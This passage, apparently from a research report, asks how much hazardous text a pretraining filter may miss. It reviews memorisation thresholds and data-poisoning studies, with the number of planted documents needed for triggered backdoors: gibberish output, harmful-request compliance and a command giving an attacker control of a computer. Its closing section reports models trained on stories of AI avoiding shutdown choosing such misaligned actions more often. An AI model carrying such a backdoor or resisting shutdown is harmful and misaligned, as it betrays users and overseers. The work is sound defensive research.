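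Tirumala and colleagues found almost no effect of the spacing between exposures, but they tested it on a model with 125 million parameters and a small corpus. They also measured accuracy over all tokens, including the many that a model can predict without having memorized the text. Larger models in the same work retained more of a batch of text they had seen once, but part of that advantage may be that larger models predict more of any text correctly.

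The recall target depends on how corpus size affects k, the number of exposures a fact takes. Wei and colleagues conclude that memorization depends on how frequent a text is relative to the whole corpus. If that is exactly right, and k also falls as N^(−2/3), making both the model and the corpus ten times larger cuts the permitted miss rate to about a fifth of its original value. If corpus size had no effect on k, the rate would fall to about 1/46 of its original value. Two corpus sizes are too few to show how close the truth is to either figure.

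A model can gain more usable knowledge from paraphrases than from exact copies. When Wei and colleagues replaced the repeated biographies with reworded versions, their 8-billion-parameter model became better at answering from a name alone, but only if there were many versions. With exam questions, however, models trained on paraphrases of a question still failed to answer the original.

Rewording a fact by reversing it may help even less. In *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) trained small models on facts about companies in both directions, for example from a company to its legal representative and from the representative to the company. Learning both directions of a fact took as much of a model's capacity as learning two unrelated facts. A developer counting exposures to a fact may therefore have to count each direction separately.

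### Storage capacity

Lu and colleagues found that the number of facts a model could memorize grew in proportion to its size. The number also rose with passes over the data, quickly at first, and leveled off at about 1,000 passes. With fewer than about 35 passes, the models memorized almost nothing accurately. But these models had at most half a billion parameters and trained on about as many bare facts as they could hold, so 35 is not an estimate of how many exposures a large model needs to learn one fact.

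Nguyen and colleagues put model capacity at 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter for their random sequences. At 1 bit per parameter, the 6.9-billion-parameter models that O'Brien and colleagues trained could store 6.9 billion bits. If each of their 550 billion training tokens contained 3 bits that the model could not have predicted, the corpus would hold about 240 times as much as the model could store. The model would have to lose most of the detail it sees. Lu and colleagues found that frequent facts tend to survive, while later facts overwrite earlier ones.

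This puts rare hazardous text at some disadvantage, but limited capacity alone does not prevent a model from storing it. On the same assumption, the roughly 70,000 documents that the strict filter may have missed would contain about 260 million bits, less than 4 percent of what the model could store. A larger model can store more rare material, which fits the finding that larger models recall more obscure papers.

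### What these counts imply for hazardous content

Suppose one hazardous passage appears 1,000 times in a corpus. To keep an 8-billion-parameter model below the recitation threshold of 16 exposures, the filter has to remove more than 98.4 percent of the copies. For a 70-billion-parameter model, with a threshold of 4, it has to remove more than 99.6 percent. If the aim is instead to keep a model from answering a question, and the threshold is 108, removing about 89 percent is enough. Switching from recitation to answering changes the permitted miss rate almost sevenfold, more than the fourfold change from making the model nearly nine times larger.

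Passages with few copies may matter more. If a specialist paper appears five times in the training data, the 8-billion-parameter model probably cannot recite it even without a filter, while a 70-billion-parameter model might. The larger model would then create a risk from text that was too rare to matter at the smaller size.

A dangerous capability seldom depends on a single passage, though. If a procedure has 20 steps, each explained in different documents, and a model has an independent 90 percent chance of learning each one, it has only a 12 percent chance of learning all 20. Under these assumptions, learning the whole procedure takes more exposures than learning any one step.

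But a user may find a missing step elsewhere, or a capable model may work it out. Lu and colleagues found that even their small models correctly predicted some facts that were not in the training data, especially types of fact that follow a pattern. Documents on related steps may also teach a model the general principles of a subject without repeating any one fact often. A filter could then keep every fact below its threshold and still let through enough text for the model to learn the subject, so estimating k for a capability requires experiments on whole domains.

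## When models begin to learn rare domains and skills

To find out when a model starts to learn a whole domain, experimenters have to control how much of that domain is in the training text. Gu and colleagues, who measured the critical share used earlier, did this with biographies of made-up people. Each biography gave a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer in five short sentences, and the wording varied each time a model trained on it. The researchers mixed the biographies into web text and trained models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They then gave each model the start of a sentence about a person to complete, and counted only exact matches as correct.

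### A sudden jump in accuracy

The table shows results for a 70-million-parameter model trained on 32 billion tokens, with 320,000 biographies making up different shares of the text. Random guessing would score 0.4 percent.

| Share of the text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10 to 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

The model learned nothing from the biographies even when they made up a fifth of the training text. For a model with 410 million parameters trained on 1.28 million biographies, accuracy jumped more sharply, from near zero when biographies were 30 percent of the text to about 80 percent when they were 40 percent. Similarly, when the share of biographies was fixed and model size varied, accuracy stayed near zero up to a critical size and then rose quickly to more than 60 percent.

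At a share of 30 percent, the biographies as a group were more common than any hazardous subject in a web corpus, since none makes up even a fifth. But there were 320,000 biographies, so each one was rare, at about one token in a million.

Longer training barely helped below the critical share. With biographies at 20 percent of the text, Gu and colleagues trained the 70-million-parameter model on 512 billion tokens, 16 times as many as before. It trained on each biography about 3,000 times and still scored near zero. Other small models have learned much of a set of invented facts within a few hundred exposures, so predicting the result requires knowing the share as well as the number of exposures.

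When biographies made up more than 40 percent of the text, the training time needed to reach a given accuracy was proportional to one over their share, as it would be if the model needed a fixed number of exposures. As the share fell below 40 percent, training time grew much faster than this. At 25 percent, the model needed more than twice as long as an exponential curve fitted to the higher shares had predicted.

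The threshold doesn't seem to be an artifact of the test or the training settings. It also appeared in the models' loss on biographies, which could have improved gradually while exact answers were still wrong. Changing the learning rate or the number of documents in each training update made little difference. Models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters had thresholds too, although Gu and colleagues could train them only briefly, on 2 billion and 1 billion tokens.

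Skills can have thresholds as well. Gu and colleagues took a corpus of mathematical web pages and replaced every document containing the word "slope" with worked examples of finding the slope between two points. Models again learned the task only when they were large enough and the examples made up a large enough share of the training data. In a typical successful run, the model trained on fewer than 5 percent of the possible problems but solved 60 percent of a random sample, so it had not just memorized answers but learned a method.

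### Capacity as a budget

Gu and colleagues explain the jump in terms of a model's limited capacity to store information. Training lowers the model's average loss over the whole corpus, so an ideal model would use each unit of capacity for whatever lowers that average most.

Suppose a fact accounts for a share f of all the predictions the model makes in training. Storing one bit of that fact lowers the average loss by f bits. The alternative is to spend the bit on ordinary web text. If a model with capacity M has a loss on web text of C + A/M^α, where C, A and α are constants, one more bit lowers that loss by αA/M^(α+1). The fact is worth learning only when

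f > αA / M^(α+1)

The right-hand side shrinks as M grows, because a large model has already learned the most useful patterns in web text and gains little from learning more. Rare facts then become a better use of its capacity. In a small model, web text is always the better use, however long training lasts.

The formula predicts that the critical frequency is proportional to model size raised to the power −(α + 1). To test this, Gu and colleagues trained models on text in which 10,000 biographies made up 1 percent of the total, with some appearing far more often than others. They looked for the frequency at which each model's accuracy dropped below 80 percent. The measured exponent was −1.152, which gives the fourteenfold drop for a model ten times larger. Their fit to the loss on web text gave an α of 0.283, which predicts a nineteenfold drop.

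These factors are larger than those from other kinds of evidence. When models of different sizes train on the same corpus, the number of exposures and their share of the corpus change together, so the comparison is direct. A model ten times larger needed about a fifth as many exposures to recite a passage, and about half as many citations to recall a paper. Gu and colleagues also tested models on real questions, using monthly views of Wikipedia pages as a stand-in for how often facts appear in training data. Larger models could answer questions about less popular subjects, but how quickly the required popularity fell with model size varied between model families. It is much better established that larger models need fewer exposures than how many fewer they need.

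A further experiment showed that removing documents can increase what a model learns. The 410-million-parameter model's accuracy was 0.4 percent when all 1.28 million biographies together made up 20 percent of the training text. Gu and colleagues then discarded nearly half of the biographies at random but kept the total at 20 percent, so each remaining biography appeared more often. Accuracy rose to 40 percent.

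A filter could have the same effect by accident. Suppose a developer gives a scientific archive a fixed share of the training mix, and the filter removes 90 percent of the archive. The remaining documents, including any hazardous ones the filter missed, would then repeat ten times as often to fill that share. To avoid this, the developer could reduce the archive's share in proportion to its size.

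If there is a threshold, it also matters which documents the filter misses. If a filter misses 2 percent of the documents on every topic, each hazardous fact becomes 50 times rarer, and many may drop below the critical frequency. A filter with the same overall recall might instead miss everything on one topic, perhaps because the documents use unusual terms. The facts in those documents would be as frequent as before, so the model could still learn them.

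### Which features a model keeps

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Larger Models Learn More* that a small model could not learn some of what a large one learns, even with unlimited data. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, unlimited data removes the data term, B/D^β, but leaves the model-size term, A/N^α. With the exponents that Huang and colleagues use, 0.46 for α and 0.51 for β, a model less than about a quarter the size of a compute-optimal one could never match its loss.

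That argument concerns average loss, so it doesn't identify what the small model would fail to learn. To find out, Huang and colleagues analyzed a simple network that learns many tasks at once, each of which is to predict some numbers from others. Each task has several features, which are patterns the network can represent internally. A feature's strength is how much representing it reduces the error on its task, and its utility is its strength multiplied by the task's frequency. A network of width N has room for N features, and it minimizes total error by keeping the N with the highest utility.

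For example, suppose three tasks make up 80, 19 and 1 percent of the training data. In each task, the first feature has a strength of 1, the second 1/4, the third 1/9, and so on. The first feature of the rare task has a utility of 0.01. Eight features of the most common task have a higher utility (the eighth has 0.80/64, or 0.0125), as do four features of the middle task. The rare task's best feature therefore ranks thirteenth, and a network of width 12 learns nothing about that task.

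If a filter removes examples of the rare task with 90 percent recall, the utility of the task's first feature falls to a tenth of its old value, and the feature drops to 42nd place. The table shows how wide a network can be before it starts to learn the rare task.

| Recall of the filter | Widest network that learns nothing about the rare task |
|---|---|
| No filter | 12 |
| 90% | 41 |
| 96% | 65 |
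| 99% | 132 |

A developer who tested these filters on a network of width 10 would find that all of them worked, and that using no filter worked just as well. At width 100, only the filter with 99 percent recall would be good enough. The exact numbers depend on how quickly the strengths fall within each task, which nobody has measured for hazardous text.

In simulations with 32 tasks, the rule predicted which tasks networks of different widths would learn. Training for ten times as many steps did not help a network learn tasks that the rule predicted it would not learn. When tasks differed in complexity, frequency alone did not predict the order in which they were learned. A complex task spreads its signal over many weaker features, so learning it may require a larger model than learning an equally rare but simple task. If this holds for language models, a model could be large enough to learn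 a few facts from a hazardous procedure but too small to learn the whole procedure.

### Why rare examples fade in small models

The ranking rule describes the best solution available to a network, but not how training arrives at it. A model adjusts its parameters after each batch of training text. An example of a rare task pushes the parameters toward solving that task, but many batches without such an example may follow, and their updates can push the parameters back. Huang and colleagues call this interference.

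They show that common tasks produce stronger updates when the model has more left to learn about them. A small model lacks the capacity to learn these tasks fully, so their updates stay strong and erase what it learned from the rare example. A large model can learn the common tasks well enough for their updates to become weak. Part of what it learned from one rare example then survives until the next, and the model can build on it.

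The simplest case is a network with a single unit and two unrelated tasks. After a rare example, the next G updates from the common task multiply the unit's alignment with the rare task by about exp(−2ηG), where η is the size of each training step. If η is 0.01, 37 percent of the alignment remains after 50 updates, but less than 0.01 percent remains after 500. With two units, each can specialize in a different task, and the network retains the rare one.

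Other work also links forgetting to a lack of spare capacity. Marek, Cho, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained small models on a mix of English and Spanish and then further on Spanish. They nearly eliminated forgetting by also training a model on text it had generated. But this did not work for a model already close to its capacity, which could only learn new material by overwriting old.

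### A test in language model pretraining

Huang and colleagues then looked for the same behavior in OLMo, an open family of language models. They trained five sizes, from about 4 million to 4 billion parameters, on up to 210 billion tokens of a standard pretraining corpus. They added two tasks to this corpus that the models could not have learned from the rest of the text.

Both tasks used 100 randomly chosen tokens, each of which stood for a hidden number from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, two of these tokens were followed by one of two label tokens, which showed whether the first number was smaller than the second. In the addition task, the third token stood for the sum of the first two, modulo 100. The researchers trained on half of each task's 10,000 possible examples and tested on the other half, so a model could do well only by learning what the tokens stood for.

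They inserted the examples at frequencies from 7.8 × 10⁻³ to 2.4 × 10⁻⁸. The lowest is one example every ten batches, or about 5,000 over a full run of 50,000 batches.

Larger models learned rarer tasks. On the addition task, only larger models trained at higher frequencies could solve problems they had not seen. On the comparison task, the advantage of size depended on frequency. At 10 to 100 examples per batch, models of different sizes with equal loss on ordinary text had similar loss on the task, though larger models needed less data to reach a given loss. At one example per batch, the smaller models stopped improving one after another, while the larger ones continued to improve. Testing only at high frequencies can therefore miss an effect of size that appears when the material is rarer.

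In another experiment, Huang and colleagues varied the gaps between examples while keeping their total number fixed. They inserted one example in every batch, or 10 every 10 batches, and so on up to 100 every 100 batches. Short gaps made almost no difference, but long ones raised the loss on the task. This result works against filtering because developers normally shuffle their training text, which spreads the documents a filter misses across training. In this experiment, spreading the examples out made the rare task easier to learn than bunching them together.

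To look for interference directly, the researchers measured gradients, which show how a batch pushes a model's parameters. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, to compare the gradient from ordinary text with the direction that would most improve the comparison task. Ordinary text contains nothing about the task, so a similarity far from zero means that the text is disturbing the task's parameters by chance.

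In the 20-million-parameter model, the similarity averaged 0.10 and varied by about 0.09 from batch to batch. In the 1-billion-parameter model, it averaged less than 0.0001 and varied by about 0.02. When a batch did contain task examples, the larger model's overall update pointed measurably toward the task, with a similarity of 0.08. These figures cover only the neurons most involved in the task, in one layer, but they fit the proposed mechanism.

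Huang and colleagues did not test models above 4 billion parameters or models trained for much longer than usual. They chose task frequencies similar to those of skills that OLMo models do learn, so rarer tasks might behave differently. They also present interference as one of several explanations, including differences in what models can represent and how efficiently they use data. For filtering, the biggest limitation is probably the choice of tasks. An artificial rule about 100 arbitrary tokens shares little with the rest of the corpus, whereas a hazardous subject builds on ordinary chemistry or biology that the model learns anyway. That shared knowledge could help models learn the hazardous part at a lower frequency than these experiments suggest.

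### Gradual learning in released models

In models trained on ordinary text, knowledge of rare subjects grows more gradually. When Smith and colleagues asked Llama models for academic references, the share that were fully correct was 30 percent for the 8-billion-parameter model, 63 percent for the 70-billion model and 72 percent for the 405-billion model. Many of the remaining references mixed details of a real paper with errors. Across 16 models, recall followed a smooth S-shaped curve that depended on both model size and the number of papers on the topic.

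Accuracy can rise smoothly with model size overall even when it reflects many separate thresholds. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested models on 1,400 factual questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Accuracy in each tier rose over a different range of model sizes. In the third tier, it rose from near zero for models with fewer than 1 billion parameters to 97 percent for the largest open models. Averaged over all tiers, accuracy rose steadily by about 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. Li assigned questions to tiers by which of six reference models could answer them, so this ordering was partly by design. But the relationship with size held across 93 open models from 19 developers.

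Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. Li found that the total number of parameters in these models predicted factual knowledge better than the number used per token. A recall target should therefore depend on the total.

Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, newer ones had not learned measurably more of these rare facts than older ones of the same size. A developer who improves a model without making it larger may therefore not need a stricter filter to keep out rare facts. This inference does not extend to skills, because models of a given size became much better at reasoning over the same period.

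### What a small test model can hide

A full training run is expensive, so developers usually test data choices on small models first. These tests can be misleading for a hazard filter. If the small model learns nothing from the documents the filter missed, the filter may have worked, or the model may have been too small to learn from them.

Suppose a 1-billion-parameter model starts to learn a subject when it makes up 0.1 percent of the training text. Based on the exponent Gu and colleagues measured, a 10-billion-parameter model would start at about 0.007 percent. If the subject makes up 0.05 percent of the unfiltered corpus, the smaller model would learn nothing about it even without a filter. Keeping the larger model from learning it would require a filter with at least 86 percent recall.

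A developer can check for this problem by training a second small model on the unfiltered text as a control. If that model also fails the test, the comparison provides no evidence that the filter works. O'Brien and colleagues ran such a control, and their unfiltered model learned the unwanted biology.

Even with an unfiltered control, a test on a small model can give false reassurance about larger models. Suppose the subject makes up 0.5 percent of the corpus and a filter with 90 percent recall cuts that share to 0.05 percent. The filter appears to work because the small model learns the subject from the unfiltered corpus but no longer sees enough of it after filtering. The 10-billion-parameter model would still learn the subject from what remains, and preventing that would require 98.6 percent recall.

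A developer could check for this by making the missed documents more common in the small model's training text. To imitate a model ten times larger, the developer would raise their share about 14-fold, here from 0.05 to 0.7 percent. The small model would then learn the subject, which would reveal the problem. This check requires a good sample of the documents the filter misses, and the factor of 14 comes from made-up biographies, so a pass would be weaker evidence than a fail.

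*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that small models' scores on standard tests are often noisy or no better than chance. Loss can reveal learning that these scores miss, but below the critical share, Gu and colleagues' models showed little improvement in loss either.

Other evidence supports using small test models. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) found that changes in training data usually affected small and large models in similar ways, and that predictions from the small model tended to be poor only when it was about 370 times smaller than the large one. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) used more than 20,000 training runs to compare rankings of training datasets based on small models with rankings based on large ones. The correlation between the rankings was below 0.75 at standard learning rates but above 0.92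 when the small models were trained at much lower rates.

But a filter that removes more hazardous text than another may well work better at both model sizes, even if neither removes enough for the larger model. Small models are therefore better suited to choosing between filters than to deciding how much recall a large model needs.

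## How many documents change a model's behavior

Data poisoning experiments come closest to measuring k directly in large models, because the experimenter knows exactly how many poisoned documents each model trained on. The unwanted behavior is usually a *backdoor*, which appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase.

### The constant-count result

Souly and colleagues got the figure of 250 documents by training models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that much text. They planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data for each of these eight setups, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

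The poisoned documents taught the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured the effect using perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, which is high for text that is hard to predict. If adding the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the output had visibly broken down. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, while no attack with 100 documents succeeded.

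The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035 percent of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest, which trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. Yet both models learned the backdoor at about the same stage of training, after a similar number of poisoned documents.

The best evidence that the attack doesn't need a fixed share of the corpus comes from models of the same size trained on half and twice the usual amount of text. In both cases, the attack failed with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded with 250, so the number needed differs by a factor of 2.5 at most. If the attack needed a fixed share, the number would differ by a factor of four.

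Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a second behavior, switching from English to German after a trigger. To save computing power, they resumed the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from the halfway point. They varied the poisoned share of the text from 0.1 to 5 percent. Models that had trained on the same number of poisoned documents switched language about equally often, whatever the share.

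The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data in fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. In these experiments, the backdoor made Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the number of harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. Experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a similar result.

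The effect of a poisoned document can fade, though. Once the language-switching backdoor worked almost every time, the researchers trained the Pythia models on clean text for at least 1,700 more updates, and the backdoor slowly weakened. The speed depended on how they had arranged the poisoned documents earlier, but they tested only three arrangements and could not find a general rule. A developer can't rely on this decay, because a filter normally keeps missing documents until the end of training.

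### Sample efficiency and dilution

A constant count seems to conflict with the finding that larger models learn from fewer examples. It need not, because in compute-optimal training the larger model also sees more clean text, which may dilute the poison. Suppose the number of documents an attack needs is proportional to

N^(−a) × D^b

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, a describes how much model size helps, and b describes how much clean text hinders. If D grows in proportion to N, the count stays constant whenever a equals b. Both could be zero, or both could be large.

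*Data Poisoning in LLMs* by Bowen and colleagues (2024) looked at model size alone and concluded that larger models are more susceptible to poisoning. Souly and colleagues consider their result compatible with this. If additional clean text weakens an attack even slightly, larger models must be slightly more susceptible for the number of poisoned documents needed to stay the same.

The backdoor results limit how large the two effects can be. The number of exposures a model needed to recite a passage fell roughly as N^(−2/3), where N is model size, when the corpus stayed fixed. If the gibberish backdoor followed that pattern and clean text had no effect, the threshold would drop by a factor of eight between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. A threshold of 250 documents at the smallest size would become about 32 at the largest, but even 100 documents were not enough for the 13-billion-parameter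 model.

Either clean text cancels most of the advantage of size, or size helps less with this backdoor than with recitation. The amount of clean text made little difference in the runs with half and twice the usual text, which favors the second explanation. But the experiment tested only three document counts, so the threshold could have halved with each tenfold increase in model size without changing which attacks succeeded. The similar timing of the backdoors makes a drop that large less likely.

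The distinction matters to a developer who trains a small model on an unusually large amount of text. If a and b are both zero, using ten times as much text with the same prevalence of hazardous content cuts the permitted miss rate to a tenth. If both are 0.5, the rate falls only to about a third, because the extra text partly protects the model.

### Behaviors that take more documents

Planting a behavior can take far more than 250 documents. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. They planted documents linking a trigger to a command that would give an attacker control of the user's computer. They then trained each model on clean data to operate a computer by typing commands, and counted how many prompts with the trigger led it to issue the attacker's command at least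 once in 32 attempts.

About 500,000 short poisoned documents made up 0.1 percent of the tokens. When the trigger was a company's name in a file path, the attack succeeded on 13 percent of prompts for the smallest model, 52 percent for the middle one and 93 percent for the largest. All three models had trained on the same amounts of poison and clean text, so for this behavior larger models learned more from the same documents.

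Attacks triggered by a rare string of characters were less successful. The table shows their success rates for different numbers of poisoned documents. The first row gives averages over three runs with 100 billion tokens. The other rows come from single runs in which the corpus grew with the model, from 15 to 40 to 100 billion tokens.

| Poisoned documents | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
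|---|---|---|---|
| About 500,000 | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |
| 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |
| 2,500 | 0.1% | not tested | 1.4% |
| 250 | 0% | 0% | not tested |

The row for 50,000 documents is too noisy to show whether the number of documents needed stays constant across model sizes. The three runs behind the figure of 4.0 percent ranged from 0.3 to 9.4 percent, so a single result of 20.8 percent is weak evidence about the effect of model size. The table does show that 250 documents were not enough. They also failed at all three sizes when the trigger was the company name.

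Document length explains part of the gap with the gibberish backdoor. The documents that Hu and colleagues planted averaged about 200 tokens, so 2,500 of them contained roughly as much text as the 250 that Souly and colleagues used. Even with that much text, the attack succeeded on at most 1.4 percent of prompts. The task was also harder, because the model had to produce an exact command in an unfamiliar format after a long period of clean training.

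Hu and colleagues conclude that filters need near-perfect recall against such attacks. As a rough check, a filter with 90 percent recall would reduce 500,000 documents to 50,000. In their results for the 4-billion-parameter model, that reduction lowered the success rate from 20.0 percent, in the run they used for comparison, to 0.8 percent. Removing 99.5 percent of the documents left the rate at 1.4 percent, probably no different from 0.8 percent given the noise. Moderate recall would have prevented most of the successful attacks, but a developer who could not accept even one attack in a hundred succeeding would need a much better filter.

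The kind of document mattered as much as the number. When the planted documents stated the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose, the company-name attack succeeded on 93 percent of prompts in the largest model. When they made up the same share of the corpus but showed example conversations instead, the attack succeeded on 3 percent. The number of documents needed in one experiment may not apply even to the same behavior if it is taught in a different way.

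### Shifting a preference

Some planted text competes with what a model learns elsewhere. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted short texts that favored one company over a rival, such as one carmaker over another. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter. They then checked whether each model assigned a higher probability to a statement favoring the promoted company than to the same statement with the names swapped. Models trained on clean text did so 52 to 55 percent of the time.

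When the planted text made up 0.1 percent of the tokens, this figure rose by 19 to 21 percentage points at every model size. The rise was similar across sizes because it seems to have a ceiling of about 20 points, which even the smallest model nearly reached. At a share of 0.001 percent, where the rise stayed well below that ceiling, it increased with model size, from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest.

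When planted text made up a fixed share of the training data, the largest model trained on 20 times as much of it as the smallest. Comparing models that trained on similar amounts of planted text is more informative.

| Planted text | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| About 270,000 tokens | 65 million parameters: +9.5 points | 709 million: +11.1 points |
| About 560,000 tokens | 150 million: +16.0 | 1.3 billion: +11.2 |
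| About 2.7 million tokens | 65 million: +18.6 | 709 million: +17.6 |
| About 5.6 million tokens | 150 million: +20.1 | 1.3 billion: +18.7 |

In each row, the larger model is about ten times the size of the smaller one, and planted text makes up about a tenth as large a share of its training data. The two models' shifts are within 2 points of each other in three of the four rows, while the second row suggests some dilution. Overall, the amount of planted text predicts the shift better than its share does, which extends the constant-count pattern to a behavior with no special trigger.

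These results are for models right after pretraining, and later instruction training removed most of the shift in the larger ones. The models were also small, and the test used only 20 statements for each of three pairs of companies. Each planted text was a few sentences long, so even 270,000 tokens meant thousands of exposures. Instilling a preference therefore seems to take many more exposures than instilling the gibberish backdoor, even though both needed similar amounts of text.

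### A theory with two scaling laws

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, ask how much poison harms a model's general quality. They trained language models with part of the text corrupted and measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, Δ. It roughly followed a power law,

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

where ε is the poisoned share of the text, C is a constant, and a is now the exponent that describes how quickly the damage grows with the share.

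The exponents a that Halder and colleagues measured were not whole numbers, so the simple argument that a should be 2 must be wrong somewhere. In that argument, a small amount of poison moves the model's parameters away from their best values by a distance proportional to ε. Near the minimum of a smooth loss function, the loss rises with the square of that distance, so the extra loss would be proportional to ε².

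They found a possible explanation in a simpler problem that they could solve exactly. It is a linear regression with many independent features, in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the signal. The learner limits how strongly any one example can count. A high limit preserves more of the rare signal but also gives poison more influence, and the best compromise depends on how much poison there is. This produces one of two exponents:

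- If there are only a few clean examples per feature, a = q/(q + 2).
- If there are many clean examples per feature, a = 2 − 2/q.

Here q describes how quickly extreme examples become rare. If q is 2, the exponents are 0.5 and 1. One poisoned example can dominate a feature until there are enough clean examples to outweigh it.

The exponent a determines how much a filter with a given recall reduces the damage. Cutting the damage to a hundredth would require 90 percent recall if a is 2, 99 percent if a is 1, and 99.99 percent if a is 0.5. If hazardous subjects resemble features with few clean examples, the first documents a filter misses would do a disproportionate share of the harm.

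This is an analogy, since the theory describes damage to general quality, not the learning of a particular behavior. By that measure, a constant number of poisoned documents would do less damage as the corpus grew, because ε would shrink. So the constant-count result cannot be a general law of poisoning. Halder and colleagues also found that the exponent and the constant changed with model size and training length, so a developer could not simply apply a curve fitted on a small model to a large one.

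### From planted documents to hazardous knowledge

A developer who uses 250 as the tolerable number of missed documents on a hazardous subject is assuming that those documents act like poisoned ones. There are several reasons to doubt this, and most suggest that learning a subject takes more documents than poisoning does.

All 250 poisoned documents taught the same rule, whereas hazardous documents cover many different facts, each with its own exposure count. The hazardous documents that a filter misses are more comparable to the poisoned ones when they are near-copies of a single protocol.

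Poisoned documents also contain an unusually large number of tokens that teach the same behavior. Each one in the gibberish experiment had at least 400 random tokens after the trigger, so learning the rule could improve at least 100,000 predictions across the 250 documents. A paper might state a crucial temperature or concentration once, in a handful of tokens, so memorizing it would reduce the training loss much less.

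A third difference is that the backdoor faces little competition from the rest of the corpus. The trigger appears nowhere else, so clean text rarely trains the model to respond to it differently. This may be why extra clean text had so little effect on the backdoor, while the made-up biographies that Gu and colleagues used had to reach a critical share of the corpus. Those biographies competed with web text for the model's capacity, whereas a single rule like the backdoor takes up almost none of it.

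Hazardous knowledge probably lies between these cases. A rare strain or reagent has a distinctive name, and few documents contradict the facts about it, so the name may work somewhat like a trigger. Hazardous knowledge also builds on ordinary science that the model learns anyway, while nothing else in the corpus helps it learn a planted trigger.

Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviors need more data. The agentic backdoor suggests that they do, though it also differed from the gibberish backdoor in other ways. Hu and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could plant a behavior that requires more than repeating a memorized string, such as writing code with flaws suited to each project. Using hazardous knowledge usually requires adapting it to the situation.

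The best evidence on how many documents it takes to teach a model a real subject is still the strictly filtered model that O'Brien and colleagues trained. It learned little of the unwanted biology, although the filter probably missed about 70,000 documents. If k were 50,000 instead of 250, the permitted miss rate would be 200 times higher. But 250 is not a safe minimum for every purpose, because an 8-billion-parameter model can recite a long passage after about 16 exposures.

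The way k scales may transfer to hazardous knowledge better than its value does. The recall a filter needs rises with corpus size as long as k grows more slowly than the corpus. This was true of the gibberish backdoor in models up to 13 billion parameters, and of planted preferences up to 1.3 billion. The biographies followed a different rule, but it also gave a nearly constant k in compute-optimal training. Results for three kinds of content therefore support using a stricter filter for a larger compute-optimal model, although none of the content is hazardous knowledge and the values of k differ by orders of magnitude.

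### Text about misaligned AI

Some developers may want to filter text that could change how a model tends to act. One concern is that stories and papers about AI systems that deceive people or seek power could teach a model to do the same. The AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios about advanced AI, disagrees. In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, it calls anything it writes "a drop in the ocean" because models learn from almost all the text ever written. This argument assumes that the effect of such documents depends more on their share of the training data than on their number.

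Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the concern on models with 6.9 billion parameters. Their test described situations in which an AI could choose an aligned or a misaligned action, such as accepting or avoiding a shutdown. For one part of the test, they generated millions of documents about AIs that chose the misaligned action in similar situations. They generated no such documents for the other part. The table shows how often models chose the misaligned action after different kinds of pretraining.

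| Training text | Situations with matching documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Most text about AI removed | 30.9% | 21.7% |
| Unfiltered web text | 44.7% | 39.6% |
| Plus 5.5 billion tokens on misaligned AI, throughout training | 50.8% | 40.1% |
| Plus 500 million tokens, in the last 9 percent of training | 67.2% | 59.8% |
| Plus 500 million tokens, in a short extra stage at the end | 73.5% | 67.9% |

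Neither the number of misaligned examples nor their share of the training data explains these results. One model trained on misaligned examples throughout, and the other only in the last 9 percent of training. The first trained on 11 times as many of them, and both trained on the same mix in that last stage. Yet the first model barely changed, while the second changed a great deal. Tice and colleagues have no clear explanation.

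The last two rows have the same amount of added text, but it made up about 1 percent of its training stage in the first and half in the second. This fiftyfold increase in concentration raised misaligned choices by only 6 to 8 percentage points, and some of that may be due to the later timing. For this disposition, the timing of the text seems to matter more than its concentration.

Even the smaller amount, 500 million tokens or about 680,000 documents, is far more than a poisoning attack uses. Much less might have been enough, because misaligned choices approached their final level early in the stage, but nobody has repeated the experiment with 250 or 25,000 documents.

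Filtering had a clear effect, but it does not establish how many documents would be tolerable either. The blocklist removed 9.3 percent of the pretraining documents, including much neutral discussion of AI, so the improvement cannot be attributed solely to removing misaligned examples. Adding documents about well-behaved AIs to the unfiltered text worked better than filtering, reducing misaligned choices from 45 to 9 percent. Unlike a backdoor, a disposition can be both encouraged and discouraged by text in the pretraining data, and its strength may depend on the balance between the two. If so, the proportion of relevant text that shows misaligned behavior would be a more useful measure than the number of such documents.

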